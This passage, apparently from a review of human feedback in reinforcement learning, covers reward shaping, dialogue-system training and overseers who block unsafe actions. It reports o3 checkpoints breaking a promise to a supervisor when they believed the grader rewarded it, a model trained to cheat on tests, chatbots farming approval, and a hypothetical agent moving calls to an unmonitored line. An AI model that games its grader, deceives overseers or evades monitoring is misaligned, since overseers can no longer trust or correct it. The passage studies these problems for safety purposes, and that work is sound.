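Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form will change the best policy in some task. A designer who knows more about the particular task has more freedom to add other kinds of reward without changing its best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues the changes to a reward function that do not change its optimal policies. For example, a designer can penalise an action that was never the best one.

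A lasting penalty therefore changes the best policy only if that policy would otherwise have included the forbidden action. This is true of the booking agent, which gets more bookings by reading out other customers' details. Suppose the designer gives a score of −4 to the state in which the agent has disclosed a stranger's booking, with γ = 1. The agent loses 4 in reward when it discloses the booking, then regains it when the call ends and the score returns to 0. It may disclose details less often early in training, but by the theorem its best policy still includes disclosure.

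### Fitting a trainer's ratings into the theorem

Trainers rate actions, whereas the potential in the theorem belongs to a state. In 2003, Eric Wiewiora and colleagues proposed a version for actions, called look-ahead advice:

F = γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a)

This lowers each learned action value by φ(s, a), which can change the ranking of actions because φ(s, a) differs between them. The agent must therefore add φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action. If the breach has a true value of 0.9, the alternatives have 0.6, and the advice for the breach is −4, the agent learns a value of 0.9 + 4 = 4.9 for the breach. Adding the advice back gives 0.9, so the trained agent still chooses the breach. If the designer forgot this step, the action the trainer objected to most strongly would get the largest boost.

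Knox and Stone point out that look-ahead advice is equivalent to Q augmentation when there are finitely many states and actions and the agent chooses actions with a rule such as ε-greedy or softmax. So the human signal has no lasting influence on which action the agent prefers, even though β never shrinks in Q augmentation.

In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to turn any advice, including raw approval, into a potential. Their agent learns a second set of action values, Φ(s, a), using the trainer's signal with its sign reversed as the reward. Once these values are accurate, Φ(s, a) = −H(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average. Rearranging gives:

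γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = H(s, a)

Plain reward addition can't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, since it kept the three-step agent from its goal. Yet the extra reward now seems to provide that guarantee, because it has the required form while still equalling the trainer's rating.

Paniz Behboudian and colleagues traced the error to the step where the agent adds the potential back. Harutyunyan and colleagues had assumed that the agent needed to correct only for the potential at the start of learning, which they could set to 0. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the correction must use the current Φ. The current Φ is minus the total approval that the agent expects, so adding it back cancels the advice. With this correction, good advice no longer sped up learning effectively.

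Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), keeps the advice out of the reward. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, then takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) − βΦ(s, a) while β shrinks to 0. Since −Φ is the total approval the agent expects, PIES is action biasing with future approval included. An agent could still repeat a loop of actions to collect approval, but only while β is large.

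### What happens when β shrinks to zero

Knox and Stone had already made β shrink in 2010 to keep the set of best policies unchanged. With a fixed β, an action-biasing agent keeps choosing actions by Q + βĤ, so a mistaken trainer can limit its performance indefinitely.

Suppose the trainer rates asking for a time 0.5 higher than listing the free slots, but listing the slots leads to bookings 5 percentage points more often. With β fixed at 4, the trainer's preference adds 2 to the score for asking, and a greedy agent never switches to listing the slots. If β falls by 2% per call, the preference adds less than 0.05 after 183 calls. An agent that has learned accurate values by then starts listing the slots, as Knox and Stone intended.

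The same schedule also weakens the objection to reading out a stranger's booking. With β = 4 at the start, Ĥ = −1 for the breach and 0 for the other three actions, and softmax at a temperature of 1, the chance of a breach changes as follows:

| Calls completed | β | All four actions earn the same | The breach earns 0.9, the others 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 1.46 | 7% | 9% |
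| 100 | 0.53 | 16% | 21% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 24% | 30% |

If all four actions earn the same reward, we expect 250 breaches in 1,000 calls without human help. The fading objection prevents only about 22 of them, while an objection held at β = 4 would prevent about 244.

Under ε-greedy, the breach rate changes abruptly. Once the agent has learned that the breach is worth 0.9 and the alternatives 0.6, the objection outweighs the difference only while β is above 0.3. After 129 calls β is no longer high enough, and the chance of a breach jumps from 2.5% to 92.5% per call. Shrinking β ten times more slowly would only delay the problem. The softmax agent whose actions all earn the same would then reach a 16% breach rate after about 1,000 calls instead of 100.

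### Advice should fade, but a prohibition should not

Advice is a prediction about the task, for example that asking for a time will lead to more bookings than listing the free slots. The agent can test this prediction against the task reward. As it gathers evidence, it needs the trainer's opinion less, and if the trainer was wrong, it should follow the evidence.

A prohibition rules out an action however much reward it brings. Suppose an agent rewarded for bookings is forbidden to read customers' details out to strangers. An increase in bookings is not evidence that customers have stopped minding, so the agent's experience with the task reward gives it no reason to relax the rule. Potential-based shaping and a fading β are good ways to handle advice because they let the task reward determine the final behaviour, but this makes them unsuitable for a prohibition against a harm that the task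 reward doesn't measure.

A designer can tell the two apart by asking whether the trainer would withdraw the objection on learning that the action earns more reward. A trainer who dislikes repeating the date would probably withdraw it if callers who hear the date again were more likely to book, but a trainer who objects to a privacy breach would still object even if the breach earned more reward.

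The agent can't make this distinction from a single disapproval button, which sends −1 in both cases. A harsher rating doesn't solve the problem either, because as β fades, even a very negative number eventually has no effect. A separate button for unacceptable actions would help only if the designer also exempted its signals from the schedule that shrinks β. The designer could then enforce those signals with either a permanent penalty or a block.

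Fading β also erases the trainer's mistakes. The case for making the human signal permanent is therefore strongest for a short list of actions that people have checked, and weak for everything a trainer disliked during a session.

### Paying an agent for approval

A designer could instead hold β constant for the whole human signal. Under reward addition, this does make an objection last, because the agent's Q for a breach permanently includes the −4. But Q also includes all the praise the agent expects to collect later, which is what drew the three-step agent into its loop. Action biasing gives a different result with the same ratings and β = 1. One step from the goal, the agent compares these totals:

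| Method | Finish | Turn back |
|---|---|---|
| Reward addition | 5 + 1 = 6 | 9.7 |
| Action biasing | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4.5 + 0 = 4.5 |

Under reward addition, turning back gains value because it leads to praise. Under action biasing, its value is 4.5 because the agent can still reach the goal two steps later. This value excludes the approval the agent would get on the way, so the agent gains nothing by arranging to be praised later.

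Recent work on large language models shows how training on scores from a grader, the process that rates a model's outputs, can affect what a more capable agent pursues. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that learn to satisfy their grader, and calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers.

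Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made the grader's and users' preferences conflict. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded one style of Python code while users preferred another, and the other copy's documents swapped the preferences. If both copies write in the style the grader supposedly rewards, the model's code is following the grader's preference rather than the users'. The researchers used documents rather than stating the preferences in a prompt because models often identify such prompts as possible tests.

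They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend towards siding with the grader was clear on some tests and mixed on others.

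In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues also report a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using it. The invented documents told each copy either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The models broke the promise at these rates:

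| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty seems to have depended largely on what it thought would score well, since its rate was 87% when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that it was honest. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second test, which involved falsifying reports. However, the late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewarded finishing did not create the dishonesty, and it was the belief that the grader rewarded honesty that changed the behaviour.

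Training a model to cheat on its tests had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues examined a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. On one coding choice, its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results support the concern about reward addition only indirectly. The documents described an automated code grader, not a person pressing a button, and the researchers did not compare ways of using the signal, so the results do not show that action biasing would have kept the models honest.

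Action biasing also has a weakness that the three-step example doesn't show. Suppose the booking agent can transfer a call to a line that the trainer can't hear, and Ĥ predicts no disapproval there. A breach on that line is worth 0.9, while asking for the time on the monitored line is worth 0.6. The agent learns from the task reward that transferring the call is worth more, so it will transfer the call under action biasing as well as under reward addition, even with β fixed at 4.

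## Training a dialogue system with expert advice

Barlier, Laroche and Pietquin (2018), in *Training Dialogue Systems With Human Advice*, tested the idea behind these imaginary booking-agent examples on a simulated restaurant service. They combined action biasing with a method that learns from recorded conversations. They wanted companies to be able to train such systems without giving customers bad service during training.

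### Why companies wrote the rules by hand

Researchers have used reinforcement learning for dialogue since the late 1990s, but most companies kept to scripts, in which a developer specifies what the system does after every possible reply. Putois, Laroche and Bretier (2010), in *Online Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, describe the industry's principle that no unpredictable user input should lead to unforeseeable behaviour. A system that works out its own strategy violates this principle. According to Orange's *From research to industry*, developers of phone services put robustness, readability and easy maintenance before performance. They stayed with simple systems even though researchers had used reinforcement learning to halve the number of failed dialogues.

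One compromise is to let a hand-written controller limit the learner's choices. In *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems*, Williams (2008) had the controller nominate one or more allowed actions at each turn, and the learner picked the one with the highest value. A ticket machine built this way can't print a ticket before it has asked where the traveller is starting from. Williams considered adjusting the reward instead, but objected that this expresses a preference when the company needs a constraint.

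Williams tested the method on a phone dialler for 50,000 AT&T employees, which could transfer a call only after trying to confirm the name. In simulation, the restricted learner eventually performed about as well as an unrestricted one and needed far fewer training dialogues. During training, it also chose its random actions from the allowed list. If the booking agent's list excluded reading out another customer's booking, random exploration would cause no breaches instead of 25.

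Orange, the French phone company, put a similar system into service in October 2009. It scheduled repair visits and took about 8,000 calls a month. Designers supplied the alternatives, such as offering the caller a time or asking for one, and the system learned which worked best. It received 30 points for an appointment, 10 for transferring the caller to a human operator and 0 if the caller hung up, and lost a point whenever it failed to hear or understand the caller.

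At first the system chose among the alternatives at random, and 51% of calls ended in an appointment. After learning, 70% did. The effect of exploration on real customers is rarely measured. Here, 19 more callers in every 100 failed to get an appointment from the untrained system than from the trained one, though many of them reached an operator. When Orange added new servers on day 20, scores dropped again because each server had to learn from scratch. Designers had approved every option, so callers got poor service during exploration but nothing unacceptable.

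In the doctoral thesis *Sur le rôle de l’être humain dans le dialogue humain/machine*, Barlier (2018) objects that rules cover only the situations their writer thought of, and a dialogue has many situations where a bad reply could do damage. Someone must also watch the system constantly to judge when it is good enough to do without the rules. Barlier wanted advice that would carry over to similar situations and fade by itself.

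### Learning from finished conversations

Batch reinforcement learning separates talking to customers from learning. A company records conversations under a policy it trusts, trains a new policy on the recordings, and tests that policy before releasing it. The policy doesn't change during a call, so developers have a fixed version to inspect. But the recordings contain no direct evidence about actions the trusted policy never took, so the company still has to explore to find better ones.

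An expert can annotate the recordings by marking steps as good or bad. Suppose the booking agent lists twelve free slots, and the caller asks to hear them again and then hangs up. An annotator who knows how the call ended can trace the failure back to the long list, whereas a live trainer would have to object to the list before knowing it would cause trouble. Each mark also belongs to one step, so the agent doesn't have to infer which action the expert meant. Barlier and colleagues add that, by comparing many conversations, an expert can spot general tendencies and turn them into rules.

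Annotating calls in batches delays the response to violations. If the agent breaches privacy in 2.5% of calls and the company annotates 100 calls at a time, we expect two or three breaches before the expert reads about any of them, whereas a live trainer could object after the first.

### TAMER-LSPI, step by step

Barlier and colleagues built on least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), a batch method that alternates between estimating action values and improving the policy. Their version, TAMER-LSPI, works like this:

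1. Collect conversations and store each step as a state s, an action a, a task reward R and a next state s′.
2. Have an expert add a rating H to the stored steps.
3. Fit the human-signal model, Ĥ(s, a) = w·φ(s, a), where φ is a list of features and w a list of weights. The weights are those that minimise Σ [H − w·φ(s, a)]² + λ × (sum of the squared weights).
4. Estimate the action values, Q(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), for the current policy π.
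5. Change the policy so that it picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a).
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the policy stops changing, then use it to collect more conversations and start the next round with a smaller β.

Step 3 is ridge regression, which fits the ratings by squared error but penalises large weights, so that a few ratings can't produce extreme predictions. Barlier and colleagues set the penalty strength, λ, to 1. Suppose the privacy breach has its own feature and the expert has rated it −1 on n occasions. The best weight is then −n/(n + λ), which is −0.5 after one objection and −0.8 after four. This shrinkage makes sense for advice that might be mistaken, but it halves the effect of the first warning about an unacceptable action.

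In step 4, LSPI looks for values that are consistent across all the recordings, so that Q(s, a) is close to R + γQ(s′, π(s′)). It solves a set of linear equations:

(A + cI)θ = b

A = Σ φ(s, a) [φ(s, a) − γφ(s′, π(s′))]ᵀ

b = Σ φ(s, a) R

The sums run over the stored steps, I is the identity matrix, and c is a constant that limits the weights, as λ does in step 3. Ĥ does not appear in these equations, so Q remains an estimate of future task reward. LSPI therefore suits action biasing, because the advice can change step 5 without distorting step 4.

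Ordinary policy iteration with exact values never makes the policy worse, because each new policy picks the actions with the highest Q. Adding βĤ removes that guarantee, so Barlier and colleagues have to assume the advice is good. They also set β to 1/k in round k, so the advice's influence disappears in the long run.

This schedule lowers β quickly. In the earlier example of a breach that brings in more bookings, the objection outweighs the extra reward only while β is above 0.3. Here β falls from 0.33 in round 3 to 0.25 in round 4, so a greedy agent would start reading out customers' bookings in round 4.

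### The restaurant experiment

Barlier and colleagues trained a neural network to simulate users, using 3,000 dialogues from the second Dialogue State Tracking Challenge (DSTC2) in which people looked for restaurants in Cambridge. Each simulated user had up to three requirements, such as cheap Swedish food, and up to three questions, such as what the restaurant's address was. The system misrecognized a requirement 30% of the time. It also received a confidence score between 0 and 1, which tended to be higher when the recognition was correct.

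The task reward was 1 if the user got a suitable restaurant and answers to every question, and 0 if either side hung up first. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a success ten turns away was worth about 0.35, which favored shorter dialogues.

The "human" advice came from a short set of rules. The system should ask the user to repeat if the confidence score was below 0.3, ask for confirmation if it was between 0.3 and 0.7, and move on if it was above 0.7. It should also answer questions. Following the rules earned a rating of +1 and most other actions earned 0, but hanging up earned −1.

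These rules are sensible but imperfect, and a learner could find better thresholds. The researchers generated each score by drawing a number from a bell curve, centred on 1 for a correctly heard requirement and −1 for a misheard one, and mapping it to the range from 0 to 1. If the standard deviation is 1, a system following the rules accepts only about 3% of misheard requirements without question, but it queries 44% of the correct ones.

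The experiment compared four ways of choosing what to say:

| Policy | How it chose |
|---|---|
| TAMER-LSPI | Highest Q + βĤ, with β = 1/k in round k |
| LSPI | Highest Q |
| Rules mixed with LSPI | The rules with a probability of 1 in round 1, falling by 0.1 per round, and otherwise the highest Q |
| Imitation | A network trained to reproduce the system's side of the DSTC2 dialogues |

The mixture is a form of control sharing that uses the rules in place of Ĥ. Barlier and colleagues replaced the prescribed action with a random one 25% of the time to imitate the gaps in real companies' rules.

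Each run began with 200 dialogues collected under the rules. In every round the researchers trained a policy, then gathered 50 dialogues with it and another 50 with ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1. They continued for 20 rounds, until they had 2,000 dialogues, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

TAMER-LSPI earned a higher average return than plain LSPI throughout. But in the early rounds, the mixture of rules and LSPI did better than both, even when random actions replaced a quarter of its rule-based ones. The researchers explain that the rules were almost optimal and that no learner could match them with so little data. A company with rules this good would serve its first few hundred customers better by following the rules than by using them as advice for a learner.

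The lead over plain LSPI lasted to the end of the experiment. Barlier and colleagues suggest that the advice led the system to explore more useful parts of the conversation. Another possible reason is that β was still 0.05 in round 20, which was enough to settle close decisions in favour of rules that were usually right.

### How far the safety claim holds

The paper presents TAMER-LSPI as a way to learn safely, but it reports only average returns and dialogue lengths, not how often the system hung up on a user or said something irrelevant. The returns show that service improved on average, which is good evidence that the system lost less reward to exploration than it would have with plain LSPI. Such failures could also have become rarer during training, but average returns can rise even if the system still occasionally does something terrible.

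The expert's advice did not guide the random exploration. Half of the new dialogues used ε-greedy, which makes one choice in ten at random. A dialogue with ten system turns therefore has a 65% chance of including at least one random action, which could be hanging up. About 900 dialogues in each run used ε-greedy, so a few hundred would have contained random actions regardless of the advice.

Hanging up was also an easy case because the advice and the task reward both discouraged it, with a system that hung up early getting 0. The experiment included nothing like the booking agent's privacy breach, where the forbidden action yields more reward than the acceptable ones.

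The simulated users were also unusually patient. Barlier and colleagues programmed them to repeat themselves or confirm whenever the system asked, because the most important advice was about when to ask. Apart from a 2% chance of ending the dialogue at random, they never gave up. Real callers who have to confirm several things in a row may well hang up, which would make the same rules look worse.

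The researchers also claim that the method is robust to bad advice. TAMER-LSPI's dialogues were longer than the other policies' at first, then became much shorter at around 300 training dialogues. The researchers infer that the system first learned from the advice never to end a conversation, then learned to ignore that advice when it didn't help.

But round 2 also begins at 300 dialogues, when β drops from 1 to 0.5, so the schedule weakened the advice then regardless of what the system had learned about it. Dialogue length is ambiguous too, because a dialogue can be short when the service is efficient or when the system hangs up on the user. A better test would deliberately reverse some of the rules and hold β constant in some runs to separate the effect of learning from that of the schedule. The method recovers from bad advice mainly by giving less weight to all advice, including good advice.

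Some evidence suggests that social feedback speeds up learning. Barlier describes work by Ferreira and Lefèvre, who gave a dialogue system extra reward for non-verbal signs of approval and less for disapproval. The system learned faster in simulation, and a 2018 study by Riou and colleagues confirmed this with real users. This finding is about learning speed, not violations.

### Expert feedback in current customer-service agents

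Today's customer-service agents use large language models, which can write almost anything, so a designer can no longer list every possible reply. Several recent projects put expert or user feedback into the reward. The earlier booking example suggests this is risky, because the agent has to make a mistake before it can learn from the penalty. Practising on stored conversations removes much of that risk.

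In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for a company's referral programme on 4,270 past conversations. The agent could look up saved customer records and write a reply to the customer's latest message, but its replies were never sent to customers. A reply earned the highest reward if the records supported its facts and it covered what a human operator had correctly told the customer.

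An early version also multiplied the reward by 0.4 + 0.6g, where g was an AI judge's score for following the company's rules. One rule was not to tell an invited customer how big a bonus the person who invited them would get. The share of written replies that a judge flagged for unsupported claims or broken rules fell from 26.7% to 17.2%. A change to the rest of the reward lowered it to 12.3%. Human assessors then reviewed 674 of the agent's answers, and the researchers turned the recurring errors into specific penalties. Replacing the general rule score with these penalties lowered the share to 8.1%.

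Multiplying has an advantage over subtracting a fixed penalty because the penalty scales with the reward. If the booking agent's breach has a reward of 0.9 and g is 0, multiplying reduces that reward to 0.36, which is less than the 0.6 for asking for the time. The breach would still have the higher reward if the best acceptable reply earned 0.3, so the method discourages breaches but does not rule them out.

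Over eight days of live use, the trained agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's scripted bot. Customers were also less likely to return within 48 hours, which suggests that the agent wasn't merely closing conversations early. Experts found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 reviewed conversation segments, below the company's limit of 5%. These results are strong evidence for the finished system in one narrow service, where the agent could look things up but not change anything.

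Stoianov and colleagues also found that approval can be a misleading measure of performance. They trained another version to match the operators' preferred way of answering, and a judge they had calibrated against human ratings preferred its replies in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. With real customers, however, this version closed fewer conversations than the one they eventually deployed (78.6% against 84.4%) and made more critical errors (2.8% against 0.9%).

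Users' own approval has similar problems. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. They used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three weights on at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
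|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly, to people who hadn't finished talking. Han and colleagues also found that their model gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for saying no. They relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this, but safety scores still fell somewhat at both weights. A company can't rely on customers to object to a privacy breach, because a caller who gets a stranger's booking details might be pleased to have them.

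The error rates in both projects describe trained models, not the attempts they made while learning. This omission matters less than it did at Orange, because customers never saw the worst attempts. Some of the risk of exploration has moved to the live trials, however. Han and colleagues had to show real users the version that kept saying goodbye to find out how people reacted. Stoianov and colleagues gave 3,821 customers an agent trained by imitation, and assessors found critical errors in 3.1% of the conversations they reviewed.

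Training with simulated users avoids even that exposure. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) scores each reply by the simulated user's next emotion: +1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −1 if negative. It then compares each score with those of other replies to the same message. *UserRL* (2025) trained agents with simulated users in eight environments and found that scoring whole conversations worked better than giving different turns different rewards. This seems to weaken the case for marking individual steps, though *UserRL*'s turn-level rewards did not come from an expert reading the finished conversation.

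Other companies keep an employee between the agent and the customer. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected feedback from Airbnb's support staff as they worked, including whether they adopted a suggested reply and why. This cut the time between retraining rounds from months to weeks. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) had operators accept or correct each suggested action, then used this feedback to train a second model that estimates when the agent is likely to be right. The system now carries out high-confidence actions itself and leaves the rest to the operator. In a test with about 15,000 customers per group, operators' active time fell by 39% without a loss of quality.

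While operators check every suggestion, they can correct a bad one before it reaches the customer. Once the system acts alone, safety depends on its confidence estimate, which can be high even when the system is wrong about an action that its training didn't cover.

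## Penalties, blocking and safety constraints

A person who reviews each of the booking agent's replies before it is sent can prevent the first breach, which a penalty cannot undo. Saunders and colleagues tested this approach in reinforcement learning. A person first blocked unacceptable actions, and then a classifier that imitated the person did so.

### Stopping an action before it happens

In their scheme, the overseer sits between the agent and the environment. At each step:

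1. The agent proposes an action a in state s.
2. If the overseer finds the action unacceptable, they send a safe one to the environment instead.
3. The agent then receives a penalty for its proposal in place of the task reward.
4. The computer stores s, a and the overseer's decision.

The researchers then train a neural network, the blocker, to predict these decisions. Once the blocker does well on examples held out from its training, it permanently replaces the person.

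The blocker scores each proposed action between 0 and 1 and stops any that score above a threshold. Letting one unacceptable action through is worse than stopping a few harmless ones, so the threshold should be low. A designer can start with a very low threshold and raise it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the task.

The penalty is still useful when a blocker is in place. Suppose the booking agent proposes a breach, the blocker makes it ask for the time instead, and 60% of such calls lead to a booking. Without a penalty, an agent that credits the result to its own proposal learns that the breach is worth 0.6, the same as asking for the time. It will keep proposing breaches, and each one the blocker misses will be a violation during training. The penalty makes such proposals rarer, so the blocker has fewer chances to fail.

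The scheme works with any learning algorithm, but the environment must be slow enough for a person to react. The harm must also be what Saunders and colleagues call "locally avoidable", meaning that a different action at the last moment can prevent it. In Pong, entering the forbidden zone is locally avoidable because the paddle can turn back just before it gets there. Losing a point is different, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. A privacy breach on the phone is locally avoidable, since the agent can change what it will say until it speaks.

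### The test on three Atari games

Two of the researchers acted as overseers. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours of training, and the blocker then replaced the person for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. The researchers prohibited the agent from entering the zone at the bottom of the Pong screen, shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, or losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

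Saunders and colleagues compared blocking with a large penalty alone. A human overseer also blocked the agents in the penalty group at first, but afterwards they only lost points for a violation. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best total return the agents ever achieved, so no gain from a violation could outweigh it. Space Invaders was a weaker test of penalties because the learning algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not outweigh the points from a whole game.

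| Game | No oversight | Penalty only | Penalty and blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Over 10,000 violations | Fewer, but never reaching a rate of zero | None |
| Space Invaders | Over 10,000 violations | Fewer, but never reaching a rate of zero | None |
| Road Runner | Over 10,000 violations (0.005 per frame) | Fewer, but never reaching a rate of zero | 0.0001 per frame |

Blocking prevented even the first violation in two of the games, which no penalty can do reliably. Agents with blocking also improved faster than agents with penalties alone and ended with much better scores. The Pong blocker worked even on agents that weren't used to train it, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

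In Road Runner, where the forbidden outcomes were more varied, the agent died in ways that the blocker failed to recognise. The death rate fell fiftyfold to 0.0001 per frame, which is still 100 deaths per million frames.

A blocker can catch every unacceptable action in testing and still miss some later. If it catches all 120 in a test set, its true miss rate could still be about 2.5%, because a blocker with that miss rate would catch all 120 about 5% of the time. If a booking agent proposes 25 breaches in 1,000 calls, a 2.5% miss rate would let through about 0.6 of them on average. This estimate assumes that later proposals resemble those in the test.

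### Why the penalties stopped working

The Pong agent kept returning to the forbidden zone despite a huge penalty for entering it. This may have been chance. Its algorithm, A3C, draws each action at random from the policy's probabilities, so it could occasionally draw a forbidden one. Or the agent may have forgotten the penalty.

Saunders and colleagues separated the two by counting how often a blocked agent still tried to enter the zone in the long run. They switched off the random draws, the learning, or both:

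| Choice of action | Learning | Attempted violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | On | 0.012 |
| Always the likeliest action | On | 0.079 |
| Random draw | Off | 0.003 |
| Always the likeliest action | Off | 0 |

The evidence points strongly to forgetting, rather than chance, as the main cause of the agent's attempts at forbidden actions. Switching off learning cut the rate of attempts to a quarter or less, both with and without random draws. With learning on, removing the random draws increased the attempts, though it should have reduced them if chance were the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a forbidden action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

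A neural network can forget a penalty it has already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The network uses the same weights for many situations, so an update for one can change its behaviour in another. Once an agent has learned to stay out of a forbidden zone, it stops collecting examples of the penalty, and thousands of updates from ordinary play gradually overwrite what it learned. It then has to enter the zone again to relearn the penalty. An agent that stores a separate estimate for each action avoids this problem, because its estimate for a forbidden action changes only when it tries that action again, but few practical agents can store a separate estimate for everything.

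Freezing the network prevents forgetting, but it also ends learning. A larger penalty can also disrupt training. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, trained a standard agent to collect apples worth 1 point each on a platform without walls. The agent learned the task when the penalty for falling off was 1 point, but training failed to converge when the penalty was 5 or 10.

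### How long a person has to watch

The blocker needs enough examples of unacceptable actions, and the overseer has to sit through everything that happens between them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as:

human time = seconds per observation × observations per unacceptable one × unacceptable examples needed

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was unacceptable, and the blocker needed 120 such examples:

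0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The agent was still a beginner, so it supplied examples quickly. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was unacceptable. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, the calculation would have been:

0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds, or about 110 days

Teaching a network to keep a paddle away from the bottom of the screen would take 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour working days. A blocker therefore takes longer to train when the agent is more competent. A company that starts with a fairly good dialogue system would face this problem from the start.

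Human oversight also takes a long time when the danger comes late in the task. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a series of rooms, agents from 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room where the player can fall from a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that overseeing this would take a year or more.

They suggest several remedies, including having the agent deliberately try forbidden actions early on, while the overseer is there to stop it. They also suggest calling the overseer only when the agent approaches danger or enters an unfamiliar situation, but the system that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of danger.

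Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, used the first remedy in simulated control tasks. They often started the agent next to an obstacle and hid the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent would not learn to stay away before the blocker had enough examples. Each label took about 0.1 seconds because collisions are easy to recognise, and the human phase lasted three to five hours per task, enough time to label 108,000 to 180,000 observations at that speed. The approach suits a simulator, where the collisions that supply the examples do no harm, but outside a simulator the person would have to stop every attempt in time.

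### Agents that look ahead

Another way to need fewer mistakes is to give the agent a model of its environment. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried this in two small grid worlds, one with fires to avoid and one with water. Their agent learned to predict the next state, used its predictions to plan, and passed its successful runs to an ordinary learner as a starting point. A person blocked unsafe moves for up to 1,000 steps before a learned blocker took over. The numbers of violations over the whole of training were:

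| Agent | Fire grid | Water grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary learner with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Planner first | 49 | 100 |
| Planner first, with blocker | 7 | 22 |

The planner alone did slightly better than the blocker alone in the fire grid and much better in the water grid. The combination worked best but did not reach zero.

The 22 violations in the water grid show that good test results don't guarantee safety. After 1,000 steps of human decisions, the planning agent's blocker had caught every unsafe move in its test set. Presumably, some states the agent met later were unlike those in the test. Prakash and colleagues had chosen a blocker with only 89% overall accuracy so that differences between the methods would show. With 2,000 steps, the blocker made no errors in the test, but they didn't report violations for that version.

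Xu and colleagues used a model to deal with harms that are not locally avoidable. In one task, a puck must reach a target without touching a barrier. Its top speed is 0.025 and it can slow down by at most 0.002 per step, so it needs about 13 steps to stop from top speed. A blocker that checks only the next move will detect the danger too late for the puck to brake.

Their agent therefore imagines several steps of its current policy before it acts. A group of four blockers scores each imagined step, and if the predicted danger at any step exceeds a threshold, a planner takes over and looks for a safe route. In five tasks, this method had fewer violations than a version of Saunders and colleagues' scheme, which succeeded only when the puck could stop at once. Violations came close to zero in the puck tasks, but not in all of the others. The researchers also saw the effects of forgetting, as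 an unblocked agent kept committing violations after its performance had levelled off.

Someone has to know how far ahead the agent must look, because if the horizon is too short, the puck still hits the barrier.

Rahtz and colleagues had people judge mistakes in imagined behaviour, before the agent had made them. Twenty contractors first spent 160 hours exploring a simulated 3D arena while trying to avoid its dangers, and a neural network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see next. The network then generated videos of imagined behaviour, including what the current reward model rated best and worst. A contractor spent 10 hours drawing a curve for each clip to show how good or bad every moment was, with negative values near the edge of the platform. The agent planned its actions using the predictive network and the reward model.

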